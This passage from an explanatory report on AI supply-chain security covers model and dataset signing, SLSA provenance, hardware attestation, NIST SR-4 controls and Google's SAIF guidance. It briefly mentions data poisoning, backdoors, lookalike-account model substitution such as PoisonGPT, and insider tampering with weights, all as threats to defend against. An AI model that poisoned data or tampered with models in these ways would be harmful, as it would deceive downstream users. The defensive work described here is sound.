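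- A dataset in one file gets one credential containing its digest. Since most dataset formats have no room for a credential, it goes in a separate file.
- A dataset in many files gets a top-level credential that lists each file as an "ingredient". A photograph in the dataset can keep the credential it got from the camera or editing program.
- The training, test and evaluation portions can each have their own credential, so a user can check that nobody moved records between them.
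- A fine-tuned model lists two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset.

With camera credentials, the first signature could date from the moment someone took the picture. An attacker who later replaced that picture on an expired domain could not forge the original credential. This works only for media that have credentials. Like other signatures, credentials do not detect changes made before signing, although the guidance presents them as a defence against poisoning in general.

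### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that a particular identity made a particular statement about specific bytes. That identity is whoever controlled the key or account at the time.

CoSAI takes a similar view in its claimant model. The user first decides whether to trust the signer, then checks the signature, and then relies on the claim. If the claim is false, the user knows whom to stop trusting. But CoSAI overstates the benefit to publishers when it says that signing makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature is evidence that the publisher released the file, so it could be used against the publisher in court.

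Suppose that a university trains the complaints company's base model, a software company publishes it, and a hub hosts it. All three sign the same files:

| Signer | What the signature shows | Changes it would reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer, when training ends | The university declared these weights to be the output of its run | Any since the end of training | Whether someone had tampered with the training system or the data |
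| Publisher, at release | The software company released these files | Any since release | Whether these are the weights that the university produced |
| Hub, at upload | The hub received these files from a particular account | Any since upload | Who controls the account, and what happened to the files before upload |

The trainer's signature is the most valuable because it covers the longest period. CoSAI describes an insider who alters a model between the end of training and its publication. Checking the trainer's signature would reveal the change, but checking the publisher's would not if the publisher signed the altered files. CoSAI recommends both signatures. Google acknowledges that even the trainer's signature can be trusted only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

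NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, and it illustrates its "signed" badge with Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA released those files, but users have to trust that NVIDIA checked that they match what Meta produced. IBM both trains and publishes Granite, so this issue doesn't arise there.

The Kaggle prototype is an example of the third case. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the hub signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's hub identity. Authors don't have to learn anything new, but the hub both vouches for their identity and does the signing, so an attacker who controlled the hub could sign in any author's name. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, make the same objection to registries that sign on behalf of authors. Users can't detect malicious changes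 made while the registry handles the file.

The signature on such a hub names the account, and the hub can restrict who signs for an organisation. OpenSSF says users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. However, they still have to know which account is Meta's. PoisonGPT's publishers would have received a valid signature under their lookalike name. Someone who registered a deleted account's name might even get a signature under the name users expect, unless the hub gives every account a permanent number and includes it in the certificate.

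### Levels of assurance

CoSAI sets out three levels of maturity for signing:

1. Basic artefact integrity. The signer treats the model as a sealed package and ties its contents to an identity.
2. Signature chaining and lineage. The signatures link a model to the models and datasets from which it came.
3. Structured attestations and policy integration. The attestations describe how somebody made the model and what properties it has, in a form that software can check against an organisation's rules.

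OMS alone reaches the first level. Companies at the third level will often receive models from suppliers at the first, and CoSAI advises them to plan for gaps in the chain.

These levels measure how much the signer says. They don't measure how hard it would be for the signer to lie. A trainer could reach the third level with a detailed and well-formatted account that is completely false. SLSA's build levels address this second question:

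| SLSA build level | What it requires | How somebody could falsify the provenance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists | Edit it |
| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build, and generates and signs the provenance | Attack the platform, or interfere from within the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own code | Find a serious flaw in the platform |

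A training run can reach level 1 with a script that records its inputs and settings. A company that trains on a managed platform can realistically reach level 2. A project linked to the model-signing software generates SLSA provenance for models built on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. This approach suits small models and short fine-tuning jobs.

Level 3 is much harder to reach for a large model. An ordinary software build takes minutes and runs unattended, while a large training run can last for months. Engineers log in to replace failed machines, change settings and restart from a checkpoint, and each intervention is a chance to alter the result. The run is also hard to isolate because it spans thousands of processors that share storage and networks with other jobs. Many developers operate their own clusters, so the people with an interest in the result also administer the platform that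 signs the provenance.

Even level 3 covers only the build. It would show that a platform trained this model on the dataset with this digest, but the dataset could still contain flipped labels.

### Hardware-backed attestation of training

SLSA provenance depends on the honesty of whoever operates the platform. Special hardware can reduce that dependence. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), three researchers at Intel Labs, designed a system for this called *Atlas*, which has nothing to do with MITRE ATLAS. It works as follows:

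1. The training code runs in a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including from the machine's administrator.
2. The processor computes digests of the software in that area and signs them, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outsider can then check which software was running.
3. A monitoring program computes a digest of every input and output, and records changes to the weights and settings during the run.
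4. At the end of each stage, the system signs this record with a key generated by the trusted environment.
5. Each record includes the digest of the attestation for every input that passed its checks, so the stages form a chain from data preparation to deployment. A public log stores the records.

This would help a trainer who rents computers from a cloud company, because the dataset's digest would no longer match if one of the company's employees swapped the dataset. Unlike a hash tree, this would also give a buyer evidence that the trainer used the dataset it published.

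The researchers built a prototype with Intel processors and used it to fine-tune BERT, a small language model, and a model for ranking search results. Training took less than 8% longer. They describe these measurements as preliminary. Their security analysis is a reasoned argument, and they don't report any attempt to attack the prototype.

The prototype also falls well short of training a large model. Support for attestation on graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training, was still limited, and the researchers left training across several machines to future work. They also assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, and they exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. For now, hardware-backed attestation looks most practical for fine-tuning jobs like those the complaints company might run.

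### How many models have signatures

The best count of signatures, by Schorlemmer and colleagues, is old. It covers Hugging Face models with at least five commits (recorded sets of changes to a repository). These models received 2.02 million commits in 2023. Contributors signed about 1,240 of them, or one in 1,600, and only 296 of those signatures were valid.

Signed commits also give a weaker guarantee than a signed model, because each signature covers a particular change and a repository can mix signed and unsigned commits. Outsiders could not check the signatures themselves, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys and declined the researchers' request for them. The researchers had to rely on the "verified" marks on the website.

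The study compared Hugging Face with three registries for ordinary software:

| Registry | Policy or tools | Signed in 2023 | Of those, valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Signing mandatory | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Optional, with a built-in signing tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Discouraged from 2018, withdrawn in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
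| Hugging Face (models) | Optional, no stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Registries that required signing had high signing rates, and good tools were associated with valid signatures. Publicity about attacks had no measurable effect, even after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers reached government agencies through a software update. The study covered only four registries, so the researchers can't rule out other explanations, but signing on Docker Hub and PyPI also changed after each registry changed its policies. Authors who had signed once were more likely to sign again, which suggests that getting started is the main obstacle.

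Nobody seems to have published a newer count for Hugging Face. The 2023 figures predate OMS, whose signatures are files in the repository and wouldn't show up in a count of signed commits. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* reports that PyPI adopted Sigstore-based attestations in November 2024 and Maven Central in January 2025. NVIDIA and IBM sign many popular models, but Hugging Face hosts more than three million, so the share of signed models is probably still tiny. If the pattern from the other registries holds, the share will stay tiny until Hugging Face requires signatures or adds them automatically at upload.

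## Provenance under NIST SP 800-53 control SR-4

A signature lets the complaints company check who made a statement about a file, but someone at the company still has to decide which files need provenance records and keep those records up to date. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) covers this work in control SR-4, which requires an organisation to document, monitor and maintain valid provenance for a list of systems, system components and "associated data".

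NIST defines provenance as a chronology of origin, development, ownership, location and changes, which can also include the people and processes involved. Ownership and location cover custody, so a record that met the definition would show that the bank complaints were on a shared drive throughout April 2026.

In its discussion of SR-4, NIST suggests that organisations decide who looks after provenance records, how to hand them over to another organisation, and how to prevent and detect unauthorised changes to them. Another aim is non-repudiation, meaning that whoever made a record can't credibly deny making it later. SR-4 doesn't mention attestations, but a digital signature is the usual way to achieve non-repudiation, so a signed provenance statement is good evidence that an organisation meets the control.

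### What to put on the list

Under SR-4, each organisation chooses the systems, system components and associated data whose provenance it must document. An agency could therefore list only its payroll servers and comply without documenting the provenance of its AI models.

SR-4 covers systems, components and associated data, but its four optional enhancements cover only systems and components. A model running in the complaints system is clearly a component. A training dataset isn't part of the running system, so the company might class it as associated data. SR-4 itself would then cover the dataset, but the enhancement on checking for alterations would not.

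The company can close this gap by declaring its datasets to be components. Its list might read:

1. Every model obtained from outside the company, with its weights, adapters, tokenizer, prompt templates, configuration files and accompanying code, as a system component.
2. Every dataset obtained from outside the company and used to train, fine-tune or test a model, including the labels, as a system component.
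3. Every file that the company or a contractor makes from these by filtering, labelling, converting, quantising, merging or fine-tuning, as a system component.
4. The provenance records, licence records and attestations for all of the above, as associated data.

Three of the enhancements concern critical components or technologies, so the company should also say which items are critical. The deployed model, its base model and the fine-tuning data would all qualify, because corrupting any of them could change how the company treats a customer.

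### The four enhancements

Three of the enhancements come from an older control on supply-chain protection, and many of NIST's examples involve hardware.

**Identity, SR-4(1).** The organisation must uniquely identify the organisations, tools, processes and people in the supply chain of its critical components. NIST considers the identification sufficient if it would support an investigation after a compromise or a change such as the sale of a supplier. For the complaints dataset, the evidence would be the names of the regulator and the labelling contractor, a code for each labeller, and the version of the program that removed duplicates. For a model, it would be the identities of the trainer, the publisher, anyone who converted the weights, and the training platform.

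Identification under SR-4 works well for a chip with a dozen known suppliers, but it is harder to apply to a base model that learned from millions of web pages whose authors are unknown. The company chooses the level of detail, so it could identify only the website or the named dataset. A hub account name is a poor identifier by itself because it can pass to a stranger.

**Track and trace, SR-4(2).** Each critical component needs a unique identifier for tracking it through the supply chain. NIST's examples are serial numbers and radio-frequency tags. The obvious equivalent for a file is its digest, but a digest changes whenever the file changes, while a serial number stays with an object even after a repair.

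A digest is computed from a file's contents, so identical copies from the official hub and an unofficial mirror have the same digest. NIST allows a component to have several identifiers, so the company should give each download its own reference number and record the digest, source and date against it. When the company fine-tunes a model, it should link the new digest to the old one so that the new model can be traced to its source.

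Under **SR-4(3), Validate as Genuine and Not Altered**, the organisation chooses controls to confirm that what it received is genuine and unaltered. Of the SR-4 enhancements, this one suits datasets and models best, because NIST lists hash verification and digital signatures among the possible methods, along with tamper-evident labels and optical tags. As evidence, the organisation saves the results of the signature and hash checks for each dataset or model.

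A hardware part is genuine if the named manufacturer made it, and genuine parts are usually sound. A genuine dataset, however, can still be poisoned if its publisher built it from corrupted sources. Conversely, when a dataset is a list of links to images, many of the images that fail an authenticity check will be harmless.

NIST also suggests watching for performance outside the specification, as a possible sign of tampering. The complaints company could compare a downloaded model's benchmark scores with the published ones. That would catch a crude substitution but not a subtle edit like PoisonGPT.

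**Supply chain integrity and pedigree, SR-4(4).** The organisation must validate the internal composition and provenance of critical technologies. NIST calls this validation the "pedigree". For software, it covers the open-source and proprietary code inside a product, with version numbers. CycloneDX also has a "pedigree" field, but it only describes a model's ancestors.

The company can inspect a dataset's composition by counting the records from each source and comparing the counts with the provenance record. It can also repeat the deduplication to check whether the result matches the published file. For a model, the evidence would be an AI bill of materials (AI BOM), the digests of the base model and training data, and a signed account of the training run.

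The company can't validate most of this evidence for a model. An engineer can open a chip or search a program for known libraries, but nobody can read a model's training datasets off its weights. The company can repeat a conversion or quantisation, but for the training run it has to rely on the trainer's records, or on hardware-backed attestation where that exists. NIST accepts supplier records as evidence of pedigree, so a company could claim to meet this enhancement largely on the supplier's word.

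### Who has to apply SR-4

Few organisations have to implement SR-4, because the control and its four enhancements are not in any of the baselines in NIST SP 800-53B. That document defines three security baselines, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm, and a separate privacy baseline. US federal agencies start from the baseline that fits their system and then adjust it.

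An agency running a high-impact system can therefore apply the whole baseline without keeping provenance records under SR-4. It has to apply the control only if it adds SR-4 itself, or if another policy or a contract requires it. Private companies are in the same position unless a customer writes SR-4 into a contract. If a supplier tells the complaints company that it "meets the SP 800-53 high baseline", the company still doesn't know how the supplier tracks datasets and models, and should ask about SR-4 by name.

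Agencies may still get some provenance information through another control, SA-4(2), which is in the moderate and high baselines. It requires developers to supply design and implementation information about a system's security controls. According to NIST, this documentation can include a version, a hash, and the source and date of a download, but developers don't have to include those details. NIST also wrote the control with security features in mind, not training data.

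### SP 800-161 and the neighbouring controls

NIST's SP 800-161, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022), explains how to apply many of the controls in SP 800-53 to suppliers. Its guidance on SR-4 turns a general duty to keep records into documents that a buyer can request. P-SSCRM's *800-161 NIST Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* matches the publication to a list of practical tasks and links SR-4 to three of them: delivering provenance, delivering a software bill of materials, and putting security terms into contracts. NIST later corrected SP 800-161, partly to clarify its advice on bills of materials.

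SP 800-161 often tells organisations to make their main contractors pass requirements down to subcontractors. The complaints company could do this with its labelling contractor, which may hire other firms to do the work. It could not do this with a stranger who uploads a free model, because there is no contract between them.

Most of SR-4 concerns keeping records. Four other controls cover actions that an organisation might take on the strength of them:

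| Control | What it requires | What it adds for the complaints company |
|---|---|---|
| SR-3, Supply Chain Controls and Processes | A process for finding and fixing weaknesses in the supply chain, and protective measures of the organisation's choice | A rule that staff may download models only through one internal store |
| SR-11, Component Authenticity | A policy for detecting counterfeits and keeping them out, and a way to report them | Staff reject a model published under a lookalike name and tell the hub |
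| CM-14, Signed Components | A block on installing chosen software or firmware without a signature from an approved certificate | The system refuses a model with no valid signature |
| SI-7, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity | Tools that detect unauthorised changes, and a planned response | The company finds out if someone alters an approved model on its own disk |

CM-14 covers software and firmware. To apply it to a model file, the company would have to decide that the file counts as software, and a dataset could hardly count as software. SI-7 also covers information, so it is the better control for datasets.

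SR-3 and SR-11 are in all three security baselines, and SI-7 is in the moderate and high ones. An agency on the moderate baseline must therefore keep out counterfeits and detect tampering, but it doesn't have to keep the history that would help it decide whether a model is counterfeit.

Mobile code is code that arrives over a network and runs on the recipient's machine. SP 800-161 also advises organisations to get it from vetted sources and to verify its source and integrity before installing it. The Python files in some model repositories appear to be mobile code, so this advice applies to them too.

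### Whether SR-4 covers licence terms

One argument for including licences starts with the word "ownership" in NIST's definition. A history of who owned a dataset is incomplete if it omits who held the rights and what they allowed others to do. SP 800-161 also treats licences and authenticity together in an example. A fictional company needs telecommunications parts that the original manufacturer no longer makes, and counterfeiters are active in the second-hand market. Before accepting any parts, the company decides to test that they are new and genuine and "that all associated licenses are valid".

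The argument against reading SR-4 as covering licences is that everything else in the control concerns who could have changed a component, and when. On this argument, "ownership" means possession. Neither the control nor its discussion mentions licences or permission for use. In the telecommunications example, NIST cites SR-11, not SR-4, for checking that parts are genuine. A separate control, CM-10, covers using software in line with contracts and copyright law, and P-SSCRM matches licence conflicts to it.

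The narrower reading is more convincing. SR-4 covers how the company got its copy and who held it before, the kind of history that mattered in the Anthropic case. It doesn't require anyone to decide whether the terms permit a particular use. However, CM-10 is about software, so a dataset's licence may not fall under either control. The complaints company can deal with this by naming licence records in its SR-4 list, as the fourth item above does. It then has to keep those records current and protect them from tampering, though a lawyer still has to judge what the terms allow.

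### NIST's overlays for AI systems

An overlay is a set of controls that NIST or another body has adapted for a particular kind of system. NIST began developing overlays for AI in 2025, and they could eventually settle how SR-4 applies to datasets and models.

The fullest text so far is NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline for a workshop in January. It covers predictive AI, with two example uses: forecasting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants. NIST wrote sample guidance for eleven controls and enhancements and listed 48 more that it might include. SR-4, SR-11 and SI-7 are among the 48 and have no guidance yet. None of SR-4's enhancements is in either group.

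The outline assumes that an organisation has already applied the moderate baseline. SR-11 and SI-7 are in that baseline, so the overlay would mainly adapt them to AI. SR-4 is not in the baseline, so including it would give organisations that adopt the overlay a new task. But if NIST adds SR-4 without SR-4(3), the overlay's provenance control would still not include a check that a model is genuine.

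The closest of the finished samples is CM-2, which covers baseline configuration, the approved record of how a system is set up. NIST says that for predictive AI this record should include machine-learning libraries, data pipelines and model configuration. An organisation that followed this advice would have a record of the components it runs, but not necessarily of their origin.

NIST planned to publish a first full draft by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. But on 20 October 2026 its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as the newest text. That day's update only changed the project's name from COSAiS, because an executive order of 29 September directed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, an organisation that wants to apply SR-4 to AI has to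 work out the details itself.

### Joint guidance on AI data security, May 2025

*AI Data Security* (2025), which NSA wrote with two other US agencies and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives more specific advice on much of what SR-4 covers, though it doesn't use the control's vocabulary. It recommends a signed provenance database to which users can only add entries, so that nobody can rewrite a dataset's history unnoticed. It also recommends that whoever changes the data sign the new version.

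The agencies divide the work between suppliers and buyers:

| Party | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Dataset curators | Attach a hash to all raw data, collect it again periodically to look for changes, and certify as far as they can that the dataset held no malicious or inaccurate material when published |
| Developers of foundation models (large models that others adapt) | Give assurances about their data and sources, certify that the training data contained no known compromised data, and ideally attest to their filtering methods with test results |
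| Organisations that use the data or models | Check hashes at download, sign each dataset on arrival, strongly consider requiring formal certification from suppliers, and be cautious about a model that comes without assurances |

The agencies also recommend checking the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the organisation should stop the run and audit the whole database. This would protect the complaints dataset after the company had accepted it, a stage that supplier attestations don't cover.

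The certification covers only *known* compromised data, so a developer who never looked for poisoning could sign it honestly. It would still be worth having, because a supplier who had found a problem would have to disclose it or sign a false statement. The complaints company should ask the supplier to date the certificate, describe the tests behind it, and report anything found later.

It is harder for curators to certify that a dataset contains nothing malicious or inaccurate. Nobody can check billions of web pages that thoroughly, and the agencies concede that filtering at this scale is a "best-effort endeavor". They are especially wary of data crawled directly from the web, which has no trusted curator and no original version to hash. One partial defence is to accept an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them.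 The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to vet crawled data to avoid it for now.

They warn that models trained on poisoned data carry the same danger. If a company applied the advice on crawled data to models, it would have to reject most open-weight language models, which were trained largely on web data. Few companies are likely to do that, so most will have to decide how much assurance to require from the developer.

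### Allied guidance on AI supply chains

The other main set of guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), first came out in October 2025. The centre published an expanded version on 5 March 2026, co-signed by agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Citations should therefore give the version as well as the title.

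The AI supply chain guidance from the NSA and its allies is wider in scope than the May 2025 guidance. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, has sections on data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the agencies link the guidance as a whole to the ATLAS entry on AI supply-chain compromise and refer readers to CycloneDX's bill of materials for machine learning. A buyer could use that format to tell suppliers which details it wants.

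MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the March version added advice to quarantine and test AI data before fully adopting it. The complaints company could keep a new dataset in separate storage, fine-tune a trial model on it, and compare the results with the current model's. This might reveal mass mislabelling that the supplier didn't know about and so could not have disclosed in a certificate, but it would probably miss a backdoor.

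## Google's SAIF guidance on the AI supply chain

SR-4 requires provenance for whatever an organisation puts on its list, but it gives little help with recording it for a dataset or a model. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which dates from June 2023, offers more specific advice based on how Google protects its own software. Chuvakin and Stone list the framework's six principles in *SAIF in the real world*. The first is to extend an organisation's existing security measures to its AI systems. The other five cover detecting attacks, automating defences, keeping controls consistent, adjusting them quickly and judging AI risks in their business context.

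In October 2023, Google applied the first principle to the supply chain in a short blog post. The detailed guidance is in the April 2024 paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues.

### Training as a software build

A software build turns source code, libraries and settings into a program. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat training as another kind of build. The datasets, base model and training framework are its dependencies, and the finished model is the package. Cleaning a dataset is a build too, with a new dataset as its output.

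If the comparison holds, AI developers face two familiar problems, which are flaws inherited from dependencies and tampering. In 2021 the Log4Shell flaw affected millions of programs through a logging library that was sometimes twelve layers deep in their dependencies, so many companies didn't know they had it. A poisoned dataset could be just as well hidden, for instance in the training data of a base model's own base model. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend provenance for both problems, but only if it is tamper-evident. A trusted platform has to generate the record during the build, in isolation from the people running the build, and sign it, so a model card written afterwards would not qualify.

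AI supply chains are only partly comparable to software supply chains. A programmer can usually patch a faulty library in a day, but removing the effects of a poisoned dataset may mean paying for another training run. Many training libraries also let engineers add data or code during a run, so a list of inputs made at the start may be incomplete. In 2023 Google wrote that SLSA, the framework for securing builds, needed no special extensions for machine learning, although it needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. By 2024 Google listed whether SLSA needed extra fields for datasets as an open problem.

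### Ten questions about a model

Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that an organisation work towards answering ten questions about any model it uses in production:

1. Who created it?
2. Which systems trained it and processed its data?
3. Has anyone changed it since publication?
4. Which version is it, and which versions are in production?
5. Which data sources did the developers use for training, testing and evaluation?
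6. How did they process or clean that data?
7. Which code frameworks did they use?
8. Which evaluations has anyone run on it?
9. Are the datasets appropriate for this training context?
10. Do the datasets have attributes, such as copyrighted material, licence restrictions or location data, that require special care and approval before training?

The complaints company could answer all ten questions for its own fine-tuning run. For the base model, it would have to rely on what the trainer had disclosed, and trainers usually disclose little about questions 5, 6 and 10.

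The third question has no equivalent for datasets. An organisation could therefore answer all ten without checking whether anyone had altered its training data.

### The metadata Google records

Google keeps a catalogue of its models and datasets and gives every version a unique identifier. Chaudhuri and colleagues list eleven fields for a model and eleven for a dataset, ten of which are the same: name, version identifier, date created, date updated, format, location, owner, schema, documentation and SHA-256 hash. The remaining field is size for a model and "classification results", meaning what kinds of data it contains, for a dataset.

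Neither list has a licence field, although the tenth question is about licences. The documentation field could include the licence terms, and the classification results might show copyrighted material, but the paper does not describe either use. The lists also lack fields for a dataset's original source and a model's base model. Google traces that lineage separately, using loading software that records the identifiers of whatever a job uses.

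Elsewhere, the paper recommends that training processes be able to use only approved datasets, and describes lineage and provenance as the basis for rules on which copyrighted material is acceptable. Staff who find a dataset in Google's catalogue can request access and compliance approval before they use it. So Google evidently reviewed permissions in 2024, but a company that copied only the published field lists would have nowhere to record the result of such a review.

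### Three ways to record provenance

Organisations often think about provenance late, and Google found it hard to add to existing training workflows. Chaudhuri and colleagues advise starting with unique identifiers and versions that nobody can change. They then describe three ways to record what each job used:

| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit logging | The libraries that load datasets and save models record each use | Staff can read or write files in ways that bypass those libraries |
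| Harvesting infrastructure logs | A program searches the storage system's logs, which cover every file access | It is often hard to tell which dataset or model a low-level log entry refers to |
| Sandbox with a manifest | Each job declares its inputs and outputs, and the sandbox records them and blocks everything else | The organisation has to require every team to run its jobs this way |

Suppose an engineer at the complaints company trains on an extra file from a personal folder. Explicit logging would not record the file if the engineer's script opened it directly. The storage logs would show that the job had read it, but someone would have to work out what it contained. Of the three, only the sandbox would prevent the problem, because it would block the script from opening the file.

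All three record what happens inside the organisation, so they would show that the company trained on a particular download, but not who had labelled the records beforehand.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) is the set of controls that determine which programs may run on Borg, the system that runs Google's software across its data centres. Google created BAB to guard against insiders and against outsiders who take over an employee's computer. It prevents any one person from changing production code without approval.

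For ordinary software, Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a process that works roughly like this:

1. More than one person reviews and approves a change to the code.
2. An approved build system, hardened against tampering, turns the code into a program.
3. The build system signs a provenance record that identifies all the source code.
4. When someone tries to run the program, software checks the record against Google's policy and admits the program only if it passes.

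BAB also protects the configuration of each job, so an insider can't run an approved program with dangerous settings. Google introduced these requirements in stages and built signing into its standard build service, so most teams did not have to change how they worked. In 2021 it published a version for other organisations, called SLSA.

In 2024, Google was still extending this approach to models. It had begun signing provenance that tied each model to the service account (an account for a program instead of a person) that ran the training job, so Google could detect an insider who overwrote the weights. Once every step had provenance, an automatic policy could also reject an unsuitable dataset or base model before anyone spent money on training.

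Chaudhuri and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that BAB and SLSA address nearly every risk in their paper and that cataloguing data deals with the rest. Reviewers can't read a billion training examples, and a catalogue entry for a poisoned dataset looks like any other. For poisoned data from outside, they themselves rely on cleaning the data early.

### Four steps for other organisations

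Few companies have anything like Borg. For everyone else, Chaudhuri and colleagues reduce the advice to four steps:

- **Capture metadata.** Record where each artefact came from, who made or changed it, and which datasets and source code went into it.
- **Increase integrity.** Over time, move to records that the system creates during the work and that nobody can alter unnoticed, and sign the artefacts themselves.
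- **Organise metadata.** Store the records so that staff can search them after an incident and software can apply rules to them.
- **Share it.** Publish the information in a software bill of materials, a provenance document, a model card or something similar.

The order of the steps suits a small company. The complaints company could begin with a spreadsheet. An insider could edit it, but it would still help the company find every model trained on a bad dataset. The third step is the easiest to neglect. If the company keeps its records as PDF files in forty project folders, it will have to open each file when a warning arrives.

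### Outside publishers as untrusted

Chaudhuri and colleagues advise treating the publisher of a model from another organisation as untrusted. This applies to both open-weight models and fully open-source ones, whose training code is public.

Users should check a model's signature themselves even if the hub labels it "verified", because an attacker may have compromised the hub. They should also be wary of provenance records that the publisher could have falsified. In 2024, Google was only exploring whether to build reusable training services that would run on the specialised chips large models need and generate provenance records outside the control of whoever started the job. It was also considering running evaluations in secure hardware and signing the scores, because users otherwise have to trust whoever reports them.

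The paper recommends gathering all this information for a review before a company launches an application or imports a library that contains a model. It suggests GUAC, an open-source tool that combines supply-chain documents into a searchable graph.

A company can't follow the advice literally, because nearly everything it knows about a downloaded model comes from the publisher. A more workable reading is to treat the publisher's claims as unproven and limit the harm if they are false, for example by loading the model on a machine that has no access to customer data.

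### What the paper left open

Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that Google's data provenance records did not yet show that data was unaltered. A record could correctly name a dataset's source even if someone had since changed the copy, and the hash in the catalogue would reveal the change only if somebody checked it. Google planned to offer dataset signing but still listed whether to sign datasets as a question for the industry.

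There was no agreed format, so Google was considering using Croissant, a format for describing datasets, to standardise each dataset before hashing it. The same data would then always produce the same digest. Other open questions in the paper are where organisations should store provenance, whether model hubs should verify it, and how to stop someone from tampering with a record before the platform signs it. Because a whole training run is hard to isolate, Google was also considering using its storage logs as a second source of evidence.

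### Provenance or an ML-BOM

The paper's last open question is whether the industry should adopt provenance or the ML-BOM, a bill of materials for machine learning. Chaudhuri and colleagues prefer provenance in SLSA's format. They argue in a footnote that it can hold the same supply chain information as an ML-BOM, and that a model card usually contains the rest. They add that they may change their minds.

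Earlier in the paper, Google gives a better reason: signed provenance also covers how the artefact was made and is harder to falsify.

One argument for bills of materials is that software can't reliably search information in free-form model cards. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) describes model cards as inconsistent in format and uneven in content, with some published as PDFs and others as web pages.

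Google wrote in 2023 that SLSA provenance lets users check whether licences are compatible. It does so only indirectly, by identifying inputs whose licences users can then look up. SLSA provenance has no dedicated field for the declared or concluded licence, while the SPDX format for bills of materials has fields for both.

A bill of materials can also cover a finished application, including software that wasn't used in training. Anyone can compile one. If a trainer publishes nothing, the complaints company can still list the files it downloaded, whereas only the trainer's platform could have produced provenance for the training run. The drawback is that a bill of materials may contain guesses by someone who didn't observe the training.

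The company therefore has good reason to keep both provenance and a bill of materials, linked by digest. It needs provenance to judge how a model was made, and a bill of materials to find affected systems quickly and track licences. Google's later advice is close to this position. Chuvakin and Stone recommend a bill of materials for training data, which they say makes provenance easier to create and gives staff something to compare the data with when they suspect poisoning. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends SLSA together with bills of materials adapted for AI, and GUAC to combine them. Mihai Maruseac of Google worked on both the 2024 paper and the coalition's, so the disagreement seems to have faded.

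### Licences and data checks in later SAIF papers

*Our Approach to Protecting AI Training Data*, a later SAIF paper by Novak, Deutscher and colleagues, covers licences, which the earlier guidance leaves out. It recommends that an organisation record the date, source, authority, consents and licences when it acquires data, and update this metadata as it processes the data. A model trained on the data may inherit some of these attributes.

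Novak and colleagues also explain how detailed the metadata should be. A label on a whole file takes little storage and is easy to check, but one restricted record can make the entire file unusable. With a label on every row, software can automatically exclude restricted rows, such as the forum posts in the merged complaints dataset. They consider labels on whole datasets workable for pretraining, where a few researchers use a few very large datasets. Fine-tuning needs row labels because more people mix examples from more places. Adding detailed labels afterwards takes a lot of work, so they advise collecting them at the time of training.

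Google checks data against its policies when an engineer configures a training job, before the job runs, so a restricted dataset is still easy to leave out.

Novak and colleagues also improve on the 2024 account of recording provenance. Automatic sensors record every read and write, but on shared systems they may link a model to data it never used, and they don't capture why somebody ran a job. Staff know the reason but make typing errors and can't label everything. The paper recommends that people add explanations to the sensors' records, preferably while writing the code that collects the data.

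### The SAIF risk map

Google also publishes a map of 15 AI risks and the controls that address them. Google's *Risks* lists data poisoning and model source tampering separately from "unauthorized training data", which includes unlicensed copyrighted material and is treated as a legal or ethical problem. This separation fits the evidence that licence review does little to stop attackers. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* makes the distinction less clear because a single question covers keeping sensitive, unauthorised and malicious data out of a model, so a company with excellent licence records might answer yes without any defence against poisoning.

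Three entries in Google's *Controls* correspond to the advice in the 2024 paper:

| Control | What the organisation should ensure | Risks it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Training Data Management | It has authority to use all training and evaluation data for the intended purpose | Unauthorised training data, inferred sensitive data |
| Model and Data Inventory Management | It tracks all data, code, models and transformation tools | Data poisoning, model source tampering, model theft |
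| Model and Data Integrity Management | It can verify the integrity of all data, models and code used to produce a model | Data poisoning, model source tampering |

The third control states dataset integrity as a goal but doesn't specify signatures, digests or any other method. In *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, Curry and Beanish suggest several products for this control, including storage that validates data and keeps old versions, and Binary Authorization, a customer-facing service related to BAB. Binary Authorization checks container images before they run, so it would miss a model that KServe downloads afterwards.

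Curry and Beanish recommend guarding against poisoning with automatic alerts for sudden changes in a dataset's statistics. These could catch a contractor who mislabelled a fifth of the complaints, but probably not an attack as small as the one by Carlini and colleagues.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's supply-chain paper

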